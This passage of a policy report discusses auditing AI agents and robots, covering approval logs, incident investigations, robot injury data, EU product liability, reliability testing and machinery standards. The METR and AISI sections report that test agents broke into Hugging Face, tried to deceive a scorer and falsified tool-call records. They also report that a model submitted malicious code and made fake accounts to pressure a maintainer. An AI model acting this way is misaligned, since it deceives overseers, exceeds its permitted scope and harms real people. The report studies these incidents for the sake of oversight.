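Zhao and colleagues demonstrate the method on invented emails, but it is easy to apply to the warehouse. Suppose the operator tells a customer that a supervisor approves every large purchase. Before opening any records, the auditor and the operator agree on a testable version of this claim: for every purchase above €5,000 that the agent made in March, a supervisor approved the supplier, item and quantity before the agent sent the order, as version 7 of the purchasing rule requires.

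The agent's software writes one log, a separate approval server writes another, and the suppliers write the invoices. The auditor finds four large purchases:

| Purchase | Agent's log | Approval server | Invoice | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tape, €9,000 | Refers to an approval | Supervisor approved this exact order beforehand | Matches | Complies |
| Shelving, €7,200 | Someone clicked "yes" in the chat window | Complete log, no approval | Matches | Violates |
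| Labels, €6,300 | Refers to no approval | Log for that hour lost | Matches | Undecidable |
| Pallets, €8,100 | No entry | No approval | Names an account that the agent shares with a human buyer | Undecidable |

The shelving order contradicts the operator's claim, no matter how many other orders the supervisor approved. The click doesn't count as approval because the agent's own software recorded it, and the rule requires an approval on the server. This finding holds only if the server's log is complete.

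The supervisor may have approved the labels, so the auditor should report the lost log as a record-keeping fault and not accuse anyone of skipping the approval. The agent may have ordered the pallets without logging the order, or the buyer may have ordered them in the ordinary way. If the agent and the buyer had separate accounts with the supplier, the supplier's records would show who placed the order.

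The method hasn't been tried on real records, and the proofs assume that whoever keeps the second record is accurate and outside the control of the team that runs the agent. A supplier fits that description better than the warehouse's own IT department.

### What METR found out about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigate on its premises for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated used an unauthorised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

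The investigators could count all this because OpenAI gave them a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. To estimate how much they were missing, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, but gaps in many transcripts reduced the share the data captured to slightly more than 90%. Their estimate, made for a real incident, resembles the action coverage rate that Nian and colleagues proposed.

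Other parts of the record were weaker. The transcripts didn't give times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones from OpenAI. The agents had also falsified some records. At least 96 transcripts contained tool calls that didn't match what had happened. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler falsification. It also couldn't rule out changes to the message board, because OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. Continuously copying the board to a recorder the agents couldn't access would have removed most of that doubt.

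#### Inferring a motive

The agents' motive was harder to establish. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they looked for ways to deceive the automated scorer. METR inferred from their written reasoning that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. A model's reasoning can be misleading, but theirs is somewhat better evidence than usual because they showed little interest in falsifying it, even though they tried to falsify their actions.

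The investigators couldn't read most of the transcripts themselves because many ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text). They gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. It missed a large amount of data for one draft figure and often adopted the attackers' point of view uncritically. METR didn't catch the model lying but wasn't confident it would have noticed. The investigators also couldn't test their explanation on the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

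OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the questions with the investigators. This scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI published its own 37-page account the same day, covering events before and after the attack. METR hadn't seen that account before publication and didn't check its claims.

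### What the UK AI Security Institute learned from replays

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, investigated an incident in its own tests the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that security staff noticed unusual transfers of data out of its research systems during a test of models' hacking skills. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

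The model had called the people it targeted "personas", so it may have attacked them because it thought they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident. They took the summary of earlier work that the model relied on just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. In some runs they let the model continue, with simulated tools so that nothing reached the internet. In others they asked it about the maintainer.

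After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the test's scope. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. With a further section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A simple mistake about who was real can't fully explain this behaviour.

Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

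These results matter to auditors because the easiest way to investigate an agent is to ask it questions. If the warehouse agent says it would never ship a recalled medicine, that is poor evidence of what it does halfway through a job.

A model may behave differently in a replay if it suspects a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays for this reason, and they think suspicion of being tested may partly explain why Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better. They didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour, which would have required detailed information about the training process.

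AISI was investigating a failure of its own test setup, so it may have had a reason to focus on the model. But it accepted that its security needed work, and it is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review. Anthropic, the model's maker, examined the same incident separately. Its paper, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. A few researchers at both organisations could read the full transcripts, and a larger group saw redacted versions.

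To replay the job that shipped the recalled medicine, an investigator would need everything the agent had read, the results of its tool calls and the same version of the model. The warehouse can save the first two, but only the provider can keep the old model available. With all three, the investigator could make the recall notice more prominent and see whether the agent chose a different box.

### What records of robot accidents contain

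Investigators of robot accidents often have much less to work with. OSHA publishes data from employers' reports of severe injuries. Each entry gives the date, employer, place, a short description and codes for details such as the type of injury. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in these reports from 2015 to 2022.

| Robot | Accidents | Injuries | Most common injuries |
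| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | 54 | 66 | Finger amputations; fractures of the head and torso |
| Mobile | 23 | 27 | Fractures of the legs and feet |

These figures can help a designer decide which parts of the body need protection. But the published reports contain no machine logs, so they can't show how fast a robot arm was moving, what its scanner detected or which command it had received. If a description mentions that a robot started unexpectedly, the cause could be a faulty sensor, a colleague pressing a button or a program moving on to its next step. The total is also too low, because employers in many states report to a state agency instead, and some descriptions may not mention that the machine was a robot.

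Deaths get more attention, but the public evidence isn't much better. In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable-packing plant in South Korea crushed a man who was checking its sensor. The police suspected it had mistaken him for a box of peppers. News reports gave this theory without any data from the robot to confirm it. Investigators may have had such data privately, but operators of similar robots couldn't learn from it.

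### Who pays the auditor, and what can they publish?

Companies usually pay the bodies that certify them, and an auditor who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. Makers also pay notified bodies, but the state supervises those bodies, and they can lose their designation. Few such controls exist for people who investigate AI agents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the company's own conditions, including that evaluators hold no equity in it and don't depend on it financially.

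Investigators who refuse payment from a company still face some pressure. METR took no fee from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. It stands by its conclusions but admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected its decisions about drafting and redactions. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and ideally let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. Unless a law required this, companies would still decide whether to keep the logs and give researchers access.

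Companies may also withhold evidence to protect trade secrets. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic argued that the information could help other AI developers.

Such reasons can be genuine, and an auditor can respect them by not publishing everything it reads. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings relied on the redacted material, so that readers could tell how much they were taking on trust.

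The number of redactions is a poor guide to the quality of a review, because auditors with limited access see little that would need redacting. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had no redactions, but it relied entirely on Anthropic's own report.

### What can an injured person find out?

After an accident in the warehouse, the model's provider might hold the agent's requests, while the robot maker holds the controller's data and the operator holds the approvals. Each firm has a reason to withhold records that would implicate it. The firms can agree by contract to use the same order number, keep their logs for a fixed period and open them to a named investigator. But an injured worker isn't a party to that contract and may need a court's help to get the records.

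The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was at fault. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who can read any logs that are disclosed.

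The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal or foreseeable use.

A recital adds that a product breaks a safety requirement if it lacks a legally required logging function. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

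Defendants can rebut every one of these presumptions, which is a reply to makers who might object to being penalised for building complicated products. A reliable log will often be the best rebuttal. If the scanner's records prove that the arm stopped in time and a falling carton caused the injury, the robot's maker has a strong defence.

The directive still leaves gaps for agents. Its disclosure orders apply to the parties to the case, and the defendants are normally makers, importers and other suppliers. If only the warehouse holds the logs, a worker who sues the robot's maker has to rely on national law to get them. A court also can't order anyone to disclose data that a ring buffer overwrote months earlier. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so the warehouse couldn't use it to recover the €36,000 it spent on tape.

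## Could one set of requirements cover both software tools and hardware?

An auditor can judge the warehouse only against written requirements. Different people currently write the requirements for the robot's arm and for the agent's purchasing tool, and they work in different ways.

Robot safety engineers choose a few fixed functions, such as stopping the arm when a person comes close, and measure how reliably each one works. People who govern software agents can't list every action in advance, so they limit what an agent may do and record what it did. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists their usual methods, which include narrow permissions for each tool, spending caps, dry runs, rollback and human approval for irreversible actions. According to the survey, stricter rules may also block harmless actions. Unlike a robot's protective stop, none of these methods has a maximum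 allowed failure rate.

Hsu (2026), in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap*, argues that existing robot safety frameworks suit deterministic systems in controlled settings, but not machines that make their own decisions in messy ones. This criticism is fair for the model controlling a robot arm, but the older methods still work for the scanner beside the arm, because the scanner's function stays the same whatever the model outputs.

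Some laboratories have to combine the two approaches because their agents both run software and operate instruments. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends enforcing travel ranges, speed limits, shutter interlocks and exposure limits in firmware or the control software wherever possible. An agent's scripts should use the same access-controlled tools as the agent itself and never open their own connection to an instrument. Agents, people at control screens and automated scripts should share one lock, so that only one of them can change an instrument at a time. In the warehouse, such a lock would keep the agent from moving the arm while a technician was using the hand-held control.

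### Which ideas from robot safety carry over?

| Idea | Equivalent for the purchasing tool | How well it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety function | Hold any order above €5,000 until a supervisor approves it | Well, because someone can specify and test it |
| Independent channel | The bank's own cap on the company's account | Well, if the agent can't change the cap |
| Safe state | No orders leave, but a person can still buy urgent supplies | Partly |
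| Validation | Test orders just below, at and just above the limit | Well, but only for the rule as written |
| Change control | Repeat the tests after a change to the model, tools or rule | Well, but changes are frequent |
| Performance level | Failure rate of the computer that runs the rule | Poorly |

The performance level in ISO 13849-1 fits software checks poorly because it measures how often a function fails to do what its specification requires. A perfectly reliable computer would still approve the order for 400 boxes of tape if the rule mistakenly counted them as cartons. The standard also has no way to compare a €36,000 loss with a broken wrist.

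Safe states are harder to define for software because people may depend on the service. A robot arm at rest with its gripper closed is usually safe, but a hospital that switches off an agent may leave patients waiting. *The Law of Stop* (2026) proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a defined minimum service running, such as enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies. It found that nothing stopped the system in four of five documented harms from AI, so the lack of a perfect safe state is a poor reason to have no way of stopping a system.

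Software actions are easier to reverse than physical ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a framework in which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI argue that stopping an agent is not enough without a way to reverse its effects. It also describes Google Cloud's call for "agent undo stacks", which bundle several actions so that someone can reverse them together. The warehouse could bundle a tape order with the matching stock entry and the robot's job to collect the delivery, but it could not undo a collision this way.

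Correcting an action automatically works better for movement than for purchases. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues for separate layers that validate what the user wants, authorise the job in its setting, and keep each movement within physical limits. The last layer changes a command as little as possible. If the model's command set the arm's speed at 1.2 metres per second and the limit was 1.0, the arm would move at 1.0. If a purchasing check similarly reduced the order for 4,000 cartons at €9 each to fit the spending limit, it would buy 555 cartons, which nobody wanted, so the check should hold the order instead.

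### How much testing would a learned model need?

Independent channels matter most when a component is a learned model. Suppose a maker wants a model to decide when the arm must stop, and relies on testing alone to show that it fails dangerously less than once in a million hours. For 95% confidence, the model must run for about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. The hours needed are about 3 divided by the maximum hourly failure rate, so showing that the rate is below a limit ten times lower takes ten times as long.

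| Rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Failure-free hours | One machine | 1,000 machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |

A test that tolerates one failure needs about 4.7 million hours. Testing to a higher confidence level also takes longer. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021), a paper on driverless cars, uses multipliers from 2.99 to 9.21 instead of a single factor of 3, with 9.21 corresponding to 99.99% confidence.

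An annex to IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, contains a similar calculation. Its table, reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), requires 30 million failure-free hours for the band that matches performance level d. This is ten times the figure above because the annex uses the stricter end of the band.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, for an observer with no prior knowledge of a program, t₀ hours without a failure give only an even chance of another t₀ hours without one. For such an observer, a robot that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50% chance of reaching 2,000 and a 10% chance of reaching 10,000.

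#### What the calculation assumes

All these figures assume that the failure rate stays constant. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that can't handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. Using a fleet doesn't solve this problem, because a thousand robots could collect 3 million hours between April and July without any of them meeting a worker in a winter coat.

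The test also has to represent real use. A robot that spends most of its time in empty aisles accumulates test hours without showing whether it can recognise people. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same program can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to predict one site's failure rate from another's.

Finally, the system must not change during the test. Daniels and Tudor explain that any software change restarts the test unless someone can justify keeping the earlier results. Littlewood and Strigini add that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the program. If a provider updated its model every month, the maker would need more than 4,100 robots running non-stop to collect 3 million hours between updates. An engineer can often show that a small change to an ordinary program can't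 affect the stop function, but this is much harder to show for a model, because retraining it to recognise parcels better may also change how it recognises people.

#### Ways to shorten the test

Simulation can provide many more hours of testing. Littlewood and Strigini accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. But the result of such a test depends on whether the simulation is accurate and whether the program that scores it can recognise every failure.

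Makers could also begin with a small fleet. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests that a new aircraft type at first needs only enough evidence to cover a few planes for six months. Experience with those planes then supports a larger fleet for the next six months. For the warehouse robot, ten machines running for six months would give 43,800 hours. If none had a dangerous failure, the maker could rule out only rates above about one in 14,600 hours. At that rate, the next hundred robots would have 30 dangerous failures in six months. The aircraft argument also relies on strong evidence from the design process that the software has no faults, which makers can't get for a learned model.

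Another proposal is to combine two sensing systems. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that a driverless car could average 10 million hours between failures using independent sensing subsystems that each average only 10,000. A fleet of 100 cars could demonstrate 10,000 hours in a few months. However, this reduction in testing depends on the subsystems failing independently. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, and the programs failed together more often than they would have by chance, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Similarly, a camera model and a radar model might both misidentify a worker carrying a mattress.

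Daniels and Tudor argue that software has no failure rate in the sense that a relay does, because it always fails under the same conditions, and they want evidence that it is safe before it enters service. They are responding to Ladkin and Littlewood, who argued in a 2016 paper that engineers can still treat a program's failures as random because nobody knows when it will meet those conditions. Neither position helps a maker whose only evidence is test hours.

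### Why a simple limiter helps

A limiter is an independent device or program that blocks anything beyond a fixed limit, such as the scanner that stops the arm. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show mathematically why a complex channel and a very simple one make a good pair. Either channel must be able to bring the system to a safe state by itself. Let p_A be the chance that the complex channel fails when someone needs it, and p_B the chance that the simple channel has any design fault at all. If assessors know both numbers, then:

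chance that the system fails when needed ≤ p_A × p_B

Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary programs would be wrong because both may fail on the same hard case. Here p_B is instead the probability that the simple channel has any fault. If it has none, it handles the hard cases too. If it has one, the formula pessimistically assumes that it fails whenever the complex channel does.

Suppose the model misses one person in 1,000, and assessors put the chance of a design fault in the scanner's safety circuit at one in 1,000. The chance that both fail is then at most one in a million for each approach. With 30 approaches a day, that is about one failure in 91 years, not counting hardware that wears out. About 3,000 representative approaches without a miss, or 100 days of work, would support the figure for the model. The figure for the scanner has to come from analysis and proof, which are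 practical only if the design is simple.

The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, and its designers had to show that it failed no more than once in 1,000 demands. A second system used hard-wired circuits simple enough that an assessor might believe they had no design faults. Such a pair causes more unnecessary stops, because either system can trigger one.

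A limiter also makes updates easier to manage. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests that a vehicle's overall failure rate may stay roughly constant while developers update the learned parts, if a safety subsystem without machine learning keeps that rate low. The warehouse would still have to check whether a new model drove towards people more often.

### An illustrative set of requirements

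The following requirements and their figures are illustrative, and no standards body has adopted them. As in ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement that a tester can verify.

1. The operator shall grade every tool and machine function by the worst harm it could foreseeably cause and by how far anyone could undo that harm, counting a day's actions together.
2. Every action shall pass through a check that the agent can't change or avoid.
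3. The stop shall work when the model doesn't respond, and shall bring the system to a state that the operator has defined in advance.
4. After a change to the model, tools, rules or settings, the operator shall repeat every test that the change could affect.

Grade 1 covers small losses that someone can undo, even if that takes effort or money. Grade 2 covers small permanent losses and large losses that someone can undo. Grade 3 covers large permanent losses and anything that could injure a person or make them ill.

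| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log | Who asked, the request, the decision, the result and the time | Also the rule's version, the data it used and any approval; an outsider receives a hash every day | Also readings from the safety system; an outsider receives a hash every minute |
| Check | At the policy enforcement point | Also a cap that someone else enforces | Also a limiter without a learned model |
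| Stop | Blocks new actions within 60 seconds | Blocks new actions within 1 second | Acts before the harm can happen, even in the slowest case |
| Tester | The operator's staff, once a year | Someone outside the team that runs the agent, twice a year | An independent assessor, before first use and after relevant changes |

The purchasing tool is grade 2 because a mistaken order could cost €36,000, but the supplier will usually take the goods back for a fee. The arm is grade 3.

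| | Purchasing tool | Arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log | Supplier, quantity, price, rule version and approval | Command, load, closest person, scanner setting, approval and stopping time |
| Check | The €5,000 rule, and a daily cap of €20,000 at the bank | A list of approved jobs, and the safety-rated scanner |
| Stop | The enforcement point refuses the next order within 1 second | The arm is at rest within 0.4 seconds after a person comes within 1.06 metres |
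| Tester | A colleague from finance tries orders of €4,999, €5,000 and €5,001, with the model on and off | An outside assessor measures stops at full stretch with the heaviest carton |

The bank's cap would block the tape order even if a tired supervisor had approved it. It would also block a sensible €25,000 order before Christmas, so someone other than the agent needs to be able to raise the cap.

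Software is also much easier to test repeatedly than hardware. A program can send 3,000 test orders to a dummy supplier in 50 minutes at one order a second. Stopping a loaded robot arm 3,000 times would take days and wear out its brakes. A common standard could therefore require many automated tests for software, and fewer tests for hardware, backed by design analysis.

Grading functions rather than whole machines also covers the release of goods to customers, which is grade 3 too because the recalled medicine could make a child ill. The limiter could be a barcode reader and a gate on the belt, with a short program that opens the gate only for batches not on the recall list. This check requires no medical knowledge, but the list must be up to date.

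#### When can an agent work without approval?

Operators will want to drop approvals once an agent has a good record. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, apply the same arithmetic as the test-hours calculation to single actions. If ε is the highest failure rate the operator will accept, the number of clean runs needed for 95% confidence is:

N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ε), rounded up

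After ten clean runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%. An operator who accepts a 10% failure rate needs 29 clean runs, and one who accepts 2% needs 149. In this system, a rejection resets the count to zero, so an agent that fails 2% of the time would need about 965 approvals on average to reach 149 in a row. At ten orders a day, that would take the warehouse more than three months.

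Taneja and Weber, whose company makes such a gate, always keep the check on 13 of their 33 classes of action, however clean the record. These include deleting repositories, changing access rights and running code from the internet. Grade 3 could follow the same rule, because a clean record doesn't make a permanent action reversible.

They also point out a weakness in their method. The count includes only runs that a person approved, so it may partly measure how well the supervisor catches mistakes. The operator can't learn from those runs alone how the agent would behave without supervision.

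### Which kind of standard should contain the requirements?

#### A new type B standard

A type B standard could cover any machine that an agent directs, and committees for particular machines could refer to it instead of writing their own. That would save a lot of work, because Europe has about 800 harmonised machinery standards, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). At the *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (European Commission, 2025), a CEN-CENELEC representative described a planned type B standard on corruption as a "first point of reference", slightly more conservative than a standard for one product.

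That standard, EN 50742, shows how long the route can take. A committee was already working on it in May 2023 (CEN-CENELEC, 2023). As of April 2026, publication was planned for October 2026, nine months after the Commission's deadline.

The machinery safety committee has also avoided the hardest part so far. Its report on machine learning (ISO, 2021) excludes AI in safety systems and AI that can act beyond set limits. A type B standard for machines couldn't cover the purchasing tool unless a machine was involved.

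#### New clauses in type C standards

A standards committee that covers one kind of machine knows how that machine injures people, so it can set exact distances, times and tests. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) ask for this detail in robotics, including for learned safety functions, with deadlines in January 2026 and January 2034.

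Progress will depend on each committee's interest. In April 2025, the CEN-CENELEC representative knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, and suggested this was because few machines seemed to use AI for safety. Separate clauses may also conflict. The warehouse's arm, driverless base and conveyor come under different type C standards. If each standard defined a log entry differently, an investigator might not be able to trace one carton from the rack to the belt.

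#### A horizontal AI standard

Of the three, only a horizontal standard could cover both the purchasing tool and the arm, because it applies across industries. The AI committees already work on logging, and BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* shows that part of their planned series on functional safety covers the use of conventional safety functions to keep an AI system safe. Makers could also use such a standard for machinery soon, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 accepts harmonised AI standards as evidence until machinery has its own.

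A text that applies to both medical software and robot arms can't specify how far a scanner should be from a walkway. If it leaves every figure to the provider's risk assessment, two warehouses could both conform even if one takes a second to stop its agent and the other takes a minute.

#### Dividing the work

Dividing the requirements among the three kinds of standard probably makes most sense. The horizontal standard would define the log fields, the agent's identity, approvals and the stop command. The type B standard would cover the connection between an agent and a machine, including the limiter and planned exits. Type C standards would set the distances, times and tests. The Commission's request allows for this division, since it already asks for both general and product-specific standards on self-evolving machines.

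If the committees can produce only one new document soon, it should be the type B standard. A company can write its own spending limits and demand logs from its software supplier, but a worker behind the rack can't negotiate a contract with the robot's maker.

### Are standards the right tool?

IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026) reports that experts from more than 20 countries spent close to eight years revising ISO 10218. Part 2 tripled in length, partly because robots had gained many new uses. An agent can change completely in far less than eight years. But a standard that specifies results can outlast many models. For example, a requirement to refuse the next order within one second applies no matter which model placed the order.

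If suitable harmonised standards are missing in Europe, the Commission can adopt common specifications instead (CENELEC, 2023). These may be quicker, but the people who build and test the machines have less control over the content. Delay is also a problem for makers of some higher-risk machines, because the Commission confirmed at the 2025 meeting that a late standard doesn't exempt them from an outside assessment.

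Critics also object to the cost of standards. Genorma sells the six-page report on machine learning, *ISO/TR 22100-5:2021* (2021), for €50.82, and a robot maker needs many longer documents. Two campaign groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, sued for free access to harmonised standards, and in March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled for them, reasoning that such standards form part of EU law. Standards bodies reply that sales pay for their work. After the ruling, CEN-CENELEC stopped offering standards for citation. It resumed in October 2024 with purely European ones, but the copyright dispute continued to hold up those based on ISO and IEC texts, which make up about half of Europe's harmonised machinery standards. The Commission had cited ISO 10218 by September 2026, but the episode shows that free access needs another source of money. Governments rely on the safety requirements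 to enforce the law, so they could pay to make at least those free.

Large companies can afford to send experts to meetings for years, and critics suspect that they shape the rules to suit themselves. One complaint to the European Ombudsman concerns JTC 21, the European committee that writes AI standards. The complainant asked the Commission for the affiliations of the committee's experts and for a working group's minutes, and argued that the process must be transparent and respect the right to participate. Defenders can answer that large firms have much of the test data and that national bodies consult the public on drafts. Consumer and trade union groups also attend the Commission's machinery meetings. In 2025 the consumer group ANEC asked how committees would avoid gaps between AI and cybersecurity rules. These groups can raise problems there, but the standards aren't written at those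 meetings. Publishing each expert's employer would be an easy improvement.

Even a well-written standard can favour large firms, because testing has fixed costs. If an assessment costs €30,000, that is €3,000 per robot for a company that sells ten and €3 per robot for one that sells 10,000. The Commission's review of its standardisation law found that small firms need a larger part in writing standards. But without a standard, a small maker has to invent its own method and persuade an assessor that it works. Grading also helps small firms, since one whose agent only updates stock records would need no outside tester.

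The most serious objection is that companies may comply with the standards without making anything safer. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 2011 against retreating into compliance-based schemes, which give people little reason to learn whether their methods work. They found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still couldn't agree on what following its recommended practices proved about a system's reliability. A warehouse could similarly have a perfect written procedure for stopping its agent but never have tested it.

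It would help to require operators to show measured results, namely how long the slowest stop took and how many planted bad orders the supervisor caught, rather than a policy on stopping. Committees would also need to learn from failures, but they now have poor data. A contractor studying machinery accidents for the Commission in 2026 found that national records were inconsistent and had limited detail, and members of the expert group wanted to know whether the machine itself had caused each accident. If operators shared their logs of stops and near misses, a committee could check before anyone is hurt whether its chosen distance is long enough.
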